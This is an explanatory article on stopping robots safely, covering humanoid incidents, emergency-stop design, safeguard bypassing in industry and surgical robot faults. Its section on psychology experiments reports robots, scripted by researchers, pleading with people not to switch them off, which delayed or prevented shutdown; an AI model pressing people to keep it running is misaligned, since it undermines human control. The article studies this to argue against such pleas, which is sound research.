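The accounts leave out who stopped the robot, how, and how long it took. When asked on X about a kill switch, Liv replied that the team had only a "networked one", according to Supercar Blondie's *'Fighter' humanoid robot sparks safety concerns after it lashes out in mid-air*. Another user objected that cutting the power would make the robot fall. But a robot hanging from a sound support cannot fall, so cutting the power immediately is the right way to stop it.

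### How balance corrections can grow in the air

A walking policy repeatedly reads the robot's state and sends new commands to its joints. LeggedGym-Ex's *Deploy to Real Robot*, a guide to training such policies, lists the usual inputs: the body's orientation and rate of rotation, the desired speed, the angles and speeds of the joints, and the previous command. It does not list whether the feet are touching the ground. REK's policy may have had other inputs, but with only these it could not have directly detected that the robot was hanging.

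The same leg movement has very different effects depending on whether the foot is touching the ground. Agility Robotics' *Training a Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* distinguishes a leg swinging freely from one planted on the ground, which can push against the rest of the robot. The company notes that designers often simplify the problem by assuming that the feet stay on the ground.

If Liv's explanation is correct, the failure probably developed roughly as follows:

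1. The robot hangs at a slight tilt, or swings a little on its rope.
2. The policy reads the tilt as the beginning of a fall and commands a correction, for example by pushing with one foot.
3. The foot meets no floor, so the leg swings instead of pushing the body upright. The swinging leg also twists the trunk in the opposite direction and shakes the rope.
4. At the next reading the tilt is still there, or has become worse, and the policy commands another correction.
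5. The corrections grow until the joints reach their limits of speed, torque or travel.

Dynamic Business likewise describes a feedback loop. A simplified formula shows when it grows. If *eₖ* is the tilt at control cycle *k*, and *g* is the share of the tilt that one correction removes, then

*eₖ₊₁ = (1 − g)·eₖ*

On the ground, *g* might be 0.5, so the tilt halves with every cycle. If the feet hang free and the corrections have no effect, *g* is 0 and the tilt stays the same. A controller that responds only to the present tilt would then repeat the same correction. For the movement to grow, either the controller must build on its earlier commands, which is possible when the previous command is one of its inputs, or the corrections must make the tilt worse. If *g* is −0.2, for example, the tilt grows by 20% each cycle and is about six times as large after ten cycles. At 50 cycles a second,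 that takes 0.2 seconds, which is too little time for a person to react.

These numbers are illustrative, and a neural network behaves less regularly than the formula. It can also give extreme commands as soon as it encounters a state unlike those in its training, without any build-up. In both cases, the remedy is to keep the policy from starting while the robot's feet are in the air.

### Checks before the balance controller starts

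The normal start-up sequence for an H1 already puts the robot's feet on the ground before it starts to balance. In MYBOTSHOP's *Unitree H1 User Manual*, the operator hangs the robot from a frame, switches it on, puts it in damping mode, in which the joints resist movement, and moves it into a preparatory posture. The operator then lowers the robot until its feet touch the ground and its body is stable, and only then activates the mode in which it steps and balances.

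A team that runs its own policy may not follow this sequence. Programmers first have to put the H1 into "develop mode", which stops the built-in motion program from sending commands. The manual requires the robot to be hanging for this step, so it is in the air just before they start their own software, and they have to remember to lower it. MYBOTSHOP warns that if the robot is not in develop mode, commands from the two programs can conflict and make it jitter. Operators can check the mode with a button combination that puts the robot in a particular posture.

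Software could check foot contact instead of relying on people to remember. A standing H1 presses on the floor with about 460 newtons, which drops to zero when the robot is hanging. The control program could refuse to start the policy until the feet had carried, say, 400 newtons for a full second, measured by sensors in the feet or estimated from the load on the leg joints. This would also prevent a start while a rope is still carrying much of the robot's weight.

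The check has to continue after the start, because someone may hoist the robot again. Running and jumping also lift both feet, but only briefly. A jump 20 centimetres high lasts about 0.4 seconds, so a robot limited to such jumps could switch to damping whenever both feet had been unloaded for half a second. In the example above, the robot would already have begun thrashing by then, but damping would stop it sooner than a person could.

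A limit on joint speed would detect thrashing whatever the cause, including a coding error of the kind suspected in May. The H1 takes up to five seconds to move into its preparatory posture, and a joint that turns 90 degrees over the full five seconds averages 18 degrees a second. A start-up limit of 60 degrees a second would allow more than three times that speed and still detect a thrashing limb. Balancing can require much faster steps, so the program would have to raise the limit once the feet were on the floor.

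Both checks can be set to react to small deviations while the robot hangs, because a false stop then does little harm. The joints go slack and the team starts again. This is also a good time to test the emergency stop. Rainbow Robotics' *E‑Stop Basics* tells users to keep the stop within reach during all first tests and to check that it stops the robot's motion before they drive the robot remotely or let it navigate. On an H1, the emergency stop is a two-button combination on the remote control that puts the robot in damping mode. Teams that run their own policy should test whether this combination still works while the policy is sending commands.

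The support needs checking too. In July the danger came partly from the falling crane, so a safety area that covers only the reach of the robot's limbs is too small. People need to stand further from the support than its height, or the team has to anchor it.

### The dancing robot in Cupertino

In the third video, a humanoid in an apron dances beside a table at a branch of Haidilao, a Chinese hot pot chain. It hits the table and sends plates and chopsticks flying. One employee grabs it from behind while trying to use a phone app, and two more join in. All three repeatedly duck its sauce-covered hands. Ngo describes the incident in *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware at Haidilao* (2026) and dates it to a few weeks before the video spread in mid-March 2026.

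According to Fox Business' *Restaurant robot goes haywire, sends tableware flying*, the robot carried on for another minute after hitting the table. It's unclear whether the app stopped it or the dance ended on its own. An employee said the only damage was a few spilled sauces.

The employee and the company explained the event differently. The employee called it human error and told The Mercury News that someone had "pressed the 'crazy dance' in a tight space" (The Daily Beast, *Restaurant Staff Struggle to Restrain Dancing Robot Causing Dining Room Chaos*). Haidilao told NBC News that staff had brought the robot closer to a table than usual at a guest's request, and that the limited space had affected its movement (Min, 2026, *Dancing robot performance goes awry, sending plates and chopsticks flying*). The company also said that the robot "was not malfunctioning or out of control" and that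 its movements were preprogrammed (eWeek, 2026, *Dancing Robot Goes Haywire at California Restaurant, Sends Plates and Food Flying*).

Both accounts can be true. A guest may have asked for the robot to come closer, and an employee may then have chosen the wrong dance. In both accounts the space was too small, but the remedy depends on the main cause. If it was the wrong dance, a clearer menu might have been enough. If the robot stood too close for its usual routine, the right dance might have hit the table as well.

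Haidilao's statement that the robot was not out of control is correct only in the narrow sense that the robot was apparently running its program as designed. Three employees could not stop it promptly, and that matters more to people within reach of its arms than whether the software had a fault.

### How to stop an AgiBot X2

The American Bazaar writes that the robot appears to be an X2 from the Chinese manufacturer AgiBot. The X2 is 1.31 metres tall and weighs 35 to 39 kilograms, depending on the version. If the robot was an X2, it had an emergency stop. AgiBot's user guide mentions an "emergency stop button" on the remote control, but the remote is a PlayStation 5 gamepad, and the operator triggers the stop by pressing three of its ordinary buttons at once. Pressing two of those three with a different third button makes the robot wave or shake hands.

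The phone app has a stop button in the upper left corner, but the user has to confirm the command on a second screen. Starting a recorded performance also takes a selection and a confirmation, so stopping the robot is no quicker than starting it. ISO 13850 requires an emergency stop to work with a single action. The three-button press may not meet that rule, and the app's stop clearly does not, because it needs confirmation.

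AgiBot has a reason to make the stop hard to trigger by accident, because it makes the joints go limp and the robot collapse. The company therefore tells users to use the stop only in an emergency, and to use a protective frame. A restaurant is unlikely to have one around a dancing robot. The X2 also has a damping mode that makes it sink slowly. That would probably be the better stop beside a table with boiling broth, although the robot could still fall.

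Other manufacturers make different choices. On the Walker, a humanoid from the Chinese company UBTECH, one key on the remote stiffens all the joints. If that does not work in time, the operator cuts the power by pressing a button on the robot's back.

| Robot and control | What the person does | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot X2, remote | Presses L1, R1 and Create together | Joints go limp, robot collapses |
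| AgiBot X2, phone app | Taps the stop button, then confirms | Joints go limp, robot collapses |
| Unitree H1, remote | Presses L2 and B together | Joints resist movement, robot sinks slowly |
| UBTECH Walker, remote | Presses C | Joints stiffen |
| UBTECH Walker, back of the robot | Presses the emergency stop button | Power is off |

The X2's remote also lasts only about five hours in continuous use, which is shorter than many restaurants' opening hours. AgiBot warns that a low battery may prevent the robot from changing modes. The emergency stop is one of those modes, so an uncharged remote could fail to stop the robot. Whoever starts the robot for the day should check the charge of both the robot and the remote.

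### What a button, a distance limit or training would have changed

Futurism reports that many viewers asked why the robot had no red button on its back. An employee was already holding it by the neck and could have reached one. If the first employee to arrive had pressed the button within five seconds, this would have prevented more than nine-tenths of the extra minute of flailing, but not the first blow to the table. The robot would have collapsed when the button was pressed, so someone would also have had to support it or push it away from the table first.

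The X2 has a power button on its back, built into the battery. Switching the robot off takes a short press and then a long press of about five seconds, which would be hard to do while it is dancing. AgiBot describes this procedure only for routine shutdown, after the joints have gone limp.

The same button would not have helped with the two H1s, because nobody could safely reach the back of a robot thrashing in the air. A test team needs a stop control held by someone who has no other task and stands out of reach of the robot and its support. In a restaurant, staff and guests may be close to the robot before anything goes wrong, so the robot needs both a button on its body and a remote carried by the person who started the dance. That person should not have to unlock a phone to stop the robot while holding it with the other hand.

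A distance limit would have helped more than a stop button, because it could have prevented the first blow whichever account of the cause is right. AgiBot asks for a clear area with a radius of at least one metre. The standard X2's arm is 44 centimetres long without the hand, and half the robot's width adds 23, so a robot dancing on the spot can reach about 67 centimetres from its centre, plus the length of the hand. One metre leaves a modest margin, but a few steps towards the table would use it up.

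AgiBot leaves it to the operator to keep this area clear. The standard X2 has an ordinary camera but no distance sensor, so a restaurant would have to mark the dance area on the floor and refuse requests to move the robot out of it. The more expensive X2 Ultra has a lidar and depth cameras, so its software could prevent a dance from starting with a table inside the dance area, and stop the dance if a guest came too close. Boran's *The robot didn't go rogue* recommends a similar default, along with a big red button and training that assumes customers will push the robot beyond its intended use.

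A trained employee would have known about the one-metre area before agreeing to the guest's request, and would have known how to use the three-button stop afterwards. NBC's technology analyst Joanna Stern said the robot must have had a kill switch but the servers could not use it at the time, according to eWeek. AgiBot calls for every operator to be trained in emergency response, and forbids people to intervene physically until the robot has stopped and its power is off. The three employees intervened before then, probably because they saw no quicker way to protect the guests.

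But training is the least dependable of the three measures if the stop remains awkward. Restaurant staff change often, and an employee may go months without needing the combination. Some may also hesitate to switch off a humanlike robot. Each new employee would need to practise the stop, ideally with the robot in a frame, and every shift would need at least one person who carried the remote and knew how to use it. A single red button would give everyone else less to remember.

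The robot later returned to work. ABC7 News' *Dancing robot restrained by staff at Cupertino restaurant after causing chaos* (2026) found it dancing more slowly, and Ngo reports that it now stands near the entrance. Dancing more slowly and away from the tables makes another collision less likely, but does not help staff stop the robot faster.

### A shop in Russia, September 2026

A video of a later incident reveals little about the cause. According to OECD's *Humanoid Robot Attacks Customer in Russian Electronics Store* (2026), another machine-written entry, a customer pushed a humanoid, which responded by kicking and punching until several employees restrained it and switched it off. It is unclear from the entry whether the robot was acting autonomously or under remote control.

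"Attack" may therefore be the wrong word. If someone pushes a balancing robot, it may step out quickly to avoid falling, which can look like a kick. An operator can also make a robot punch. The X2's remote, for example, has button combinations for a fist strike and a palm strike with either arm. The remedy depends on which happened, so an investigator would first need to find out who held the remote and which commands the robot recorded.

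## Whether people will press the switch

The Cupertino employees wanted to stop the dancing robot but had no quick way to do it. Psychologists have studied the opposite case, where a person can easily reach the switch but hesitates to use it. The robot in these experiments is harmless and has an ordinary off switch, so the experiments measure reluctance to switch off something that seems alive, which is only one reason someone might not press an emergency stop.

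### Robots that ask to stay on

In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) had people play the code-breaking game Mastermind for eight minutes with iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with a movable face. An experimenter in another room controlled the robot, which gave some participants clever suggestions and others poor ones, and either asked politely to make a suggestion or insisted that it was its turn. Written instructions had warned participants that switching the robot off would erase its memory and personality forever. After the game, the experimenter told the participant by walkie-talkie to switch it off with a dial. The robot immediately pleaded to stay on, and its speech slowed down as the participant turned the dial.

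Bartneck and colleagues excluded 11 of their 49 participants, mostly because of a software error. The other 38 all switched the robot off. On average they took 34.5 seconds with the clever, polite robot, 17.7 with the polite robot that made poor suggestions, 15.3 with the clever, pushy one and 11.8 with the one that was neither clever nor polite. Turning the dial took less than two seconds. Some people argued with the robot during the rest of the time. In WGBH's *No mercy for robots* (2013), Bartneck recalls them saying things like "No! I really have to do it now, I'm sorry!"

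Only eight people played with the clever, polite robot, and their times varied so much that the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 54 seconds. Every participant heard the plea, so the experiment could not measure the plea's effect.

Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching ...*, tested whether people would switch off a robot. Their 85 participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid, planning a week and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. Nao joked and talked about itself with some of them and kept to the task with the rest. A voice from a loudspeaker then told them, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot." Nao responded to 43 of them by saying it was scared and asking them not to.

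Thirteen of those 43 people left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who heard no plea. Those who switched it off waited an average of 10.0 seconds after a plea and 4.7 seconds without one. The delay was longest, at 14.4 seconds, when the robot had previously kept to its task, compared with 6.2 seconds after a chatty conversation. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the sudden emotion conflicted with people's impression of the robot as a machine. If so, a plea from a plain industrial robot might delay people more than one from a talkative companion robot.

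The 14 people who left Nao on could give more than one reason. Eight felt sorry for it, and six did not want to act against its will. Three said the choice was theirs, two wondered whether it would keep interacting with them, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised by the plea.

### Whether the effect holds

Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024) came closest to a replication in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*. They told 106 students in Hungary at the outset to switch Nao off after a task on a tiled board. As each student was about to do so, Nao asked to stay on, saying it was afraid of the dark. Thirty-five students did not switch it off at first, including some who told the experimenter that they did not know what to do. The experimenter assured the undecided ones that it was safe, and in the end everyone switched the robot off. Students who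 had supervised the robot did not differ significantly in their decisions from those who had worked with it as an equal.

| Experiment | Participants | Instruction | Plea | Left the robot on | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartneck and colleagues | 38 | Switch it off | Yes | 0 | 11.8 to 34.5 s |
| Horstmann and colleagues | 43 | Switch it off if you like | Yes | 13 (30%) | 10.0 s |
| Horstmann and colleagues | 42 | Switch it off if you like | No | 1 (2%) | 4.7 s |
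| Őrsi and colleagues | 106 | Switch it off after the task | Yes | 35 (33%) | 19.6 s |

The times are not directly comparable. Bartneck and colleagues started timing at the instruction, so their figures include the plea, while the other two teams started timing after the plea. Horstmann and colleagues excluded people who did not press the button, but Őrsi and colleagues included them.

In both Nao experiments, about a third of the people who heard the robot's plea left it on, but only Horstmann and colleagues had a comparison group without the plea. All 38 of Bartneck's participants also heard a plea and switched the robot off, which would be extremely unlikely if a third of people generally refused. One possible explanation is that Bartneck's participants were alone with the robot, while Őrsi's experimenter sat behind a partition in the same room. An unsure student could easily ask the experimenter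 for help, which counted as not switching the robot off.

The plea also affects some people more than others. In Horstmann's experiment, people with very negative attitudes to robots took about the same time to switch the robot off whether or not it pleaded, as did people with little interest in technology. People who liked robots and technology were the most likely to hesitate, and a company might well choose such people to work with its first humanoid.

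Oberlender and Erel (2025), in *It was Tragic*, tested reactions to a robotic arm without a face or voice. Forty students sorted screws for about two minutes while the arm moved as if it were watching them. They then switched it off. For half of them, all the motors lost power at once and the arm collapsed, while for the others it slowly folded itself up before the power went off. Seventeen of the 20 who saw the collapse described it in negative terms such as "dying" or "lifeless", and 17 of the 20 who saw the arm fold described it neutrally, for example as going to sleep.

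Oberlender and Erel did not measure hesitation, and each student switched the arm off only once, so it is unclear whether someone who has watched a robot collapse is slower to press the switch the next time. But an onlooker sees a sudden loss of power in a Category 0 stop, so stopping even a plain industrial arm can feel unpleasant.

### From the laboratory to an emergency

Nobody in these experiments was in danger, and the participants had as much time as they wanted. Bartneck's participants also believed they were about to destroy the robot's personality, whereas an emergency stop normally erases nothing and can be reset. A person who sees a robot crushing a colleague's hand has a much stronger reason to act and much less reason to feel guilty. Using Bartneck's 34.5 seconds as the emergency reaction time in a risk assessment would therefore be wrong.

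Other differences could make people slower in an emergency. The experimenters told participants when they could or should switch the robot off, but in an accident someone has to notice the danger and decide without being told. Fear may also make it harder to act. Őrsi and colleagues found that students who reported more tension after Nao's plea were more likely to leave it on. This is weak evidence because two of the four tension questions were about whether the student had been unsure or had found the decision hard, so the result may show little more than that undecided students did not press the button.

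The difficulty people had with Nao's button probably carries over better. Of the 71 people in Horstmann's experiment who tried to switch the robot off, 35 needed more than one attempt, and eight of those needed between four and seven. Eleven needed help from the experimenter. A short press on Nao's button produces a status report, and only a long press shuts the robot down. The experimenter had explained this to everyone beforehand, and they were in a quiet room with a robot that was not moving dangerously. Horstmann and colleagues measured hesitation only up to the first press, so their times do not include the repeated attempts.

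The hesitation probably matters most at early warning signs, such as a strange noise or a near collision. Nobody has been hurt yet, there seems to be time to think, and pressing the button feels optional, much as it did for Horstmann's participants. If the plea caused the same extra delay of about five seconds here, a humanoid walking at half a metre per second would travel about 2.5 metres further before anyone pressed the button.

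### Safeguards that people bypass

A crew tired of interruptions may disable a safeguard for everyone, whereas hesitation delays only a single stop. The German accident insurers studied this in the metalworking industry. For *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (2006), Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues questioned about a thousand safety experts and examined about 200 machines in detail. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) reports that around 37 per cent of protective devices were bypassed at least temporarily, on newer machines as well as old ones.

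DGUV, the insurers' umbrella organization, repeated the survey between 2020 and 2022, this time across all industries. Its *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024) is based on 839 respondents, most of them safety professionals. They estimated that workers bypassed safeguards on 27.2 per cent of machines, permanently on 10 per cent and for particular tasks on 17.2 per cent. A permanent bypass is especially dangerous because it also affects people who do not know about it.

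The two surveys provide no clear evidence that bypassing has declined in metalworking, where the insurers first measured it. The earlier figure, 37 per cent, is the share of safeguards bypassed in metalworking, while the later figure, 27 per cent, is the share of machines with bypassed safeguards across all industries. In wood and metal companies, the later estimate was 39.6 per cent of machines. Even so, 57 per cent of respondents thought that bypassing had become less common over the previous ten years.

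Respondents most often associated bypassing with troubleshooting and clearing faults (63 per cent), followed by setting up or adjusting a machine (52 per cent) and repairs (51 per cent). Workers doing these jobs often need to watch the machine move or make it move precisely. If the manufacturer has not provided a safe way to do that, they have an incentive to bypass the guard. Hofmann (2022) writes in *Playing Dangerously with Fire* that workers experience safeguards as harassment when the safeguards do not suit how the machine operates.

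DGUV did not ask about false stops or emergency stop buttons, so the survey cannot show how many bypasses followed nuisance trips. But the link is plausible, because after each false stop someone has to find and clear a fault, which is the task respondents named most often. Only 15 per cent said that workers frequently or permanently bypassed devices such as light barriers, compared with 45 per cent for movable guards. DGUV attributes the difference to these devices getting in the way less. A light curtain that kept stopping a humanoid for no reason would lose this advantage.

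A bypass on a robot may also be harder to see than a bridged contact, because an operator can lengthen a heartbeat timeout or make a monitor less sensitive without changing anything visible on the outside of the robot.

Half of the respondents said that a superior had known about a case of bypassing, and only 17 per cent could rule this out. DGUV gives an accident rate of 36.8 per cent for companies that tolerated bypassing, about twice the 17.9 per cent for companies that did not. This does not prove that tolerance caused the accidents, since safety officers may learn what managers had been tolerating only after an accident. More than a fifth of respondents had seen a manufacturer's staff bypass safeguards, and in several cases the fitters had explained how to do it.

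Workers may also underestimate the danger. DGUV's *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen* (2021) reports that most people who work at a machine with a bypassed safeguard know about the bypass, but few feel at greater risk. Experts attribute more than a quarter of accidents at machines to such bypasses.

Making the robot friendlier is unlikely to make people more patient with its mistakes. *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 50 people grew more suspicious of a humanoid when it made errors, especially if it was an expressive conversation partner. The experiment was not about false stops. Someone who distrusts the robot may press the button sooner, but someone who distrusts its monitor may ignore an alarm or switch the monitor off.

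### Designing for the person at the switch

The clearest lesson from the experiments is that a robot should not plead when someone switches it off. In Horstmann's experiment, one short plea raised the share of people who left the robot on from 2 to 30 per cent. Designers should also prevent accidental pleas, which a robot that generates its own conversation might produce. The simplest solution is for the stop to silence the robot as well as halt its movements. Employers can also tell staff that an emergency stop does not erase the robot's memory, if this is true.

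A slow, graceful shutdown like the one Oberlender and Erel tested makes sense at the end of a shift. In an emergency, the robot should stop as quickly as it safely can, even if onlookers find that unpleasant to watch. A humanoid may still need to lower itself slowly to avoid falling on someone.

The emergency stop also needs one unmistakable control that works with a single short press and does nothing else. Nao's button is an ordinary power button, so requiring a long press is a reasonable way to prevent accidental shutdowns. On an emergency stop, that requirement would make many people's first attempt fail. Responding to a short press with a status report is especially confusing, because the robot appears to have received the command but keeps running.

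People must also be able to press the button without fear of blame. Two of Horstmann's participants left the robot on partly because they were afraid of doing something wrong, even though their jobs were not at risk. An employee who stops a production line has more reason to worry. Employers should state in writing that anyone may press the button, including visitors and temporary staff, and that nobody will be punished for an unnecessary press made in good faith. Supervisors should ask what the person saw, because even a mistaken press may reveal that the robot moves in a way that frightens people. They should not count presses against an employee or deduct the lost production from a bonus.

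Nearly half of DGUV's respondents wanted management to take tougher action against bypassing safeguards, and two thirds wanted it to commit clearly to preventing the practice. But if managers only punish bypassing, workers may just hide it better. Managers should first find out which task the safeguard was obstructing and provide a safe way to do it, such as a slow mode with a hold-to-run switch.

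Quick recovery from a false stop reduces the temptation to bypass the safeguard. If a robot stops falsely once an hour and each recovery takes five minutes, the crew loses 40 minutes in an eight-hour shift. If recovery takes 30 seconds, it loses four minutes. The savings should come from finding the cause and restarting programs faster, not from shortening the inspection before the reset. For example, a screen can show which sensor triggered the stop, so the operator knows where to look first. If the same sensor keeps causing false stops, someone has to repair or adjust it, because with a fast reset the crew would otherwise learn to clear the alarm without looking.

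An employer can also measure hesitation on site. In an unannounced drill, a supervisor could place a dummy in the path of a slow-moving robot, with a second person ready to stop it, and time how long staff take to press the button. The supervisor should record failed attempts separately from hesitation, because a better button can fix failed attempts, but hesitation may require training or a clearer promise that nobody will be blamed.

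## Surgical robots: when stopping can harm the patient

There can be a good medical reason to hesitate before stopping a surgical robot, whereas waiting to stop a warehouse robot usually gains nothing. A surgical robot that stops during an operation still has its instruments inside the patient. The team then has to finish the operation some other way, or close the incisions and try again another day.

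The best-known surgical robot is the da Vinci, made by the American company Intuitive Surgical. A surgeon controls it from a console, looking into a viewer and moving two hand controls. A cart beside the patient copies the movements with thin instruments that enter the body through small incisions. The cart's four arms carry up to three instruments and an endoscope, the camera that provides the image in the viewer.

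### What the surgeon loses

According to a draft manual for the da Vinci Si, an older model, the robot first reacts to any fault by locking all its arms, including those that work properly, then beeping and displaying a message (Intuitive Surgical, 2014). If the fault concerns one arm, a light on that arm turns yellow or red. Staff can still press a button to free an arm and move it by hand, although it is slightly harder to move than usual.

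Pressing the red Emergency Stop button has much the same effect. The surgeon can no longer move the instruments or the endoscope, and they stay in their last commanded position. Holding position is a reasonable default because an instrument that went limp could drop onto tissue, and one that opened its jaws could release a blood vessel. Closed jaws stay closed, but Intuitive Surgical warns that their grip may weaken. A stop could loosen the robot's hold on a bleeding vessel, and the surgeon could not tighten it from the console.

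The robot classifies each fault as recoverable or non-recoverable. After a recoverable fault, someone touches "Recover" on a screen, and the system continues two seconds later. A non-recoverable fault requires a restart.

| Event on the da Vinci Si | Class | What the team has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Fault whose cause has gone | Recoverable | Touch Recover |
| Lasting fault in one arm | Recoverable | Disable the arm and continue with the others, or stop using the robot |
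| Someone presses Emergency Stop | Recoverable | Touch Recover |
| Someone unplugs the patient cart | Recoverable | Restore the power, or use the battery to remove the robot from the patient |
| Someone presses Emergency Power Off, on the back of the cart | Non-recoverable | Remove the instruments and restart |
| Internal fault that the system cannot clear | Non-recoverable | Remove the instruments and restart |

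Touching Recover leaves fault detection on, so the robot stops again at once if the cause remains. But Intuitive Surgical tells staff to use Recover only if they thoroughly understand the fault. Otherwise the arms could move uncontrollably by up to 2 centimetres, and the surgeon's hand controls by up to 5. Inside an abdomen, 2 centimetres can be enough to reach a large blood vessel. On machinery under ISO 13850, by contrast, a reset must not set anything in motion.

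A fault is called "recoverable" because the software permits recovery, but the fault may still persist. ECRI's *Intuitive—da Vinci X and Xi Surgical Systems* (2018), a notice from an American patient-safety organization, concerns a manufacturing variation that could cause a persistent recoverable fault and leave an arm unusable.

A restart is much more disruptive. The team first has to remove every instrument, though the endoscope may stay in. If an instrument is gripping tissue and the surgeon cannot open its jaws from the console, an assistant opens them with a special tool. If removing an instrument would endanger the patient, someone has to watch its arm closely for movement throughout the restart. The picture also disappears from the viewer and touchscreen during the restart, so the surgeon may be unable to see whether newly released tissue is bleeding.

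Restarting a surgical robot does not clear every fault. ECRI's *Intuitive—da Vinci Si and Xi Surgical System Surgeon Side Consoles* (2017) describes a failing circuit board that could cause a non-recoverable fault and make the surgeon's console unusable. Intuitive had received no reports of injuries from the problem.

### One fault, from alarm to repair

Intuitive Surgical's *Faults on the da Vinci® Xi™ Surgical System Patient Cart Arms* (2015), a safety notice to hospitals, covers fault code 23008. The system compares readings from two position sensors in each arm joint. Some of the second sensors, all from one manufacturing lot, failed early, and the system stopped because the readings no longer matched. The steps below combine this notice with the manual for the older Si, so details may differ on the Xi.

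1. **Stop.** The arms lock, the alarm sounds, and the light on the affected arm turns yellow.
2. **Secure the instruments.** The surgeon and the assistant at the patient's side establish what each instrument is holding. If one is closing a blood vessel, they need another way to control the bleeding before they remove it.
3. **Read the error code.** The screen identifies the fault, and staff can open the event log on the touchscreen or at the surgeon's console. In the United States they can telephone the manufacturer at any hour.
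4. **Try to recover.** If the sensors agree again, the operation continues. If not, the robot stops again.
5. **Choose how to continue.** The team can disable the arm and work with the other three, abandon the operation, or convert it, which means finishing with another surgical technique. Once disabled, the arm stays off until the next restart.
6. **Quarantine the robot.** The notice does not tell hospitals to withdraw a robot that has shown the fault, but it would be sensible to keep it away from the next patient and save the event log.
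7. **Service it.** Intuitive checks the system remotely and replaces the arm.

Restarting at step 5 might bring the arm back briefly, but it would not repair the sensor, and the team would have to take out all the instruments first. The start-up tests can also reveal this fault, and that is a much better time to find it, though a sensor that fails only occasionally may pass the tests.

The sensor that failed was the one used to check the primary sensor. The primary sensor may still have been correct, in which case the arm was in no danger of moving to the wrong place and the stop was false. With only two readings, the system can detect a disagreement but cannot determine which reading is wrong. A third sensor could identify the wrong reading and let the surgeon finish the step before anyone disabled the arm, but it would also add another part that can fail.

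Intuitive Surgical knew of no injuries from this fault, but it warned that converting to open surgery might expose the patient to more complications, because open surgery has historically had more of them. Intuitive's *Important safety information* also lists longer surgery and more time under anaesthesia as risks of converting. The company has a commercial interest in stressing these risks, and surgeons often choose open surgery for more difficult cases, which makes open surgery's record look worse. Still, changing technique during an operation does keep the patient under anaesthesia longer. Conversion does not always require a large incision, because the surgeon can often continue with laparoscopy (keyhole surgery with hand-held instruments).

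### Interrupted operations in the US, 2000 to 2013

The largest study of how often this happens is now old. In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016), Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues used MAUDE, a public database in which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of suspected problems with medical devices. They searched more than 2.9 million records from 2000 to 2013 for the names of surgical robots and their makers, and removed duplicates. Much of the information was free text, so they wrote software to extract the type of operation, the malfunction and the surgical team's response, and checked its results by hand.

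The 10,624 events included 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths. In 1,104 of the events (10.4 per cent), the team interrupted the operation to restart the robot (334 cases), convert to another technique (780) or reschedule (270). The three counts add up to more than 1,104 because some teams took more than one of these steps, for example restarting the robot and then converting anyway.

| Malfunction | Reports | Restarted | Converted | Rescheduled | Filed as injury or death |
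|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System errors | 536 | 231 | 330 | 133 | 24 |
| Lost or blurred picture | 275 | 53 | 145 | 94 | 18 |
| Broken or burnt pieces falling into the patient | 1,557 | 3 | 38 | 5 | 120 |
| Electrical arcing or damaged tip covers | 1,111 | 2 | 18 | 0 | 193 |
| Instruments moving or failing unexpectedly | 1,078 | 31 | 93 | 21 | 54 |
| Other malfunctions | 5,092 | 20 | 62 | 13 | 56 |

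System errors are cases in which the robot's safety mechanisms detected a problem and stopped the robot. More than 60 per cent of these reports involved a conversion, but fewer than 5 per cent were filed as an injury or death. Arcing, in which current jumps from an instrument and can burn tissue, rarely interrupted an operation, yet 17 per cent of those reports were filed as injuries. The robot's stops therefore mainly prevented the operation from going as planned, and more of the injuries came from malfunctions that seldom interrupted surgery. The comparison is rough because one report can belong to several categories.

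Malfunctions found before the operation began rarely changed the plan. Of the 1,019 that staff found at this stage, only 20 led to rescheduling and two to another technique, probably because a team can replace a part or fetch another robot more easily when no instrument is inside the patient.

These figures do not give a failure rate. Only 2 per cent of the reports were voluntary. Nearly all the others came from manufacturers and distributors, and even manufacturers with a duty to report can report only the failures they learn about. Surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations in the US during the period, so 780 conversions would be one in roughly 2,240 operations. Hospitals that counted their own operations reported conversions caused by equipment failure in 0.9 per cent of cases on average, or one in about 110, which is about twenty times as high.

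A rise in reports also doesn't mean that the robots became less reliable. Intuitive changed its reporting practice in 2012, and publicity about the risks of robotic surgery in 2013 probably encouraged more reports. Most of the injuries and deaths cannot be attributed to a stop. For half of the 86 deaths that Alemzadeh and colleagues examined individually, the reports cited the inherent risks of surgery. Their categories also don't separate necessary stops from false ones, and a designer needs that breakdown to set a trigger.

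### Newer counts and recalls

*Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a 2026 review, still calls this the most comprehensive adverse-event data. Newer studies cover far fewer operations but count all of them, so they can give a rate. *Exploring robotic total hysterectomies* reports malfunctions, mostly of the console, monitor or camera, in 3.4 per cent of 295 hysterectomies with the Senhance, a competing robot. That is about ten cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 2 to 6 per cent. *The Hugo™ RAS system in gynecologic robotic surgery* covers roughly 445 operations with another competitor, the Hugo. Surgeons switched to another surgical approach in six of them, twice because the console malfunctioned.

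FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Da Vinci* (2026) covers 219 units and concerns ball screws, threaded shafts that help drive an instrument into and out of the patient. Intuitive had introduced a test in 2022 to find bent or misaligned screws before they broke. But the test did not show service technicians whether an arm had passed, so surgeons kept using arms that had failed. In November 2025 the company told hospitals to stop using the affected systems immediately and wait for a technician.

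Another recall involved robots that could fail to stop when they should. According to the FDA, outdated firmware in the viewer of some systems could make one or both displays go dark. Surgeons lose depth perception if one display fails and cannot see the operation at all if both do. The robot does not detect a fault, so the instruments stay active and could injure tissue while the surgeon cannot see them. Holding the instruments still as soon as both displays fail would be an obvious improvement, because the surgeon cannot use them without seeing them.

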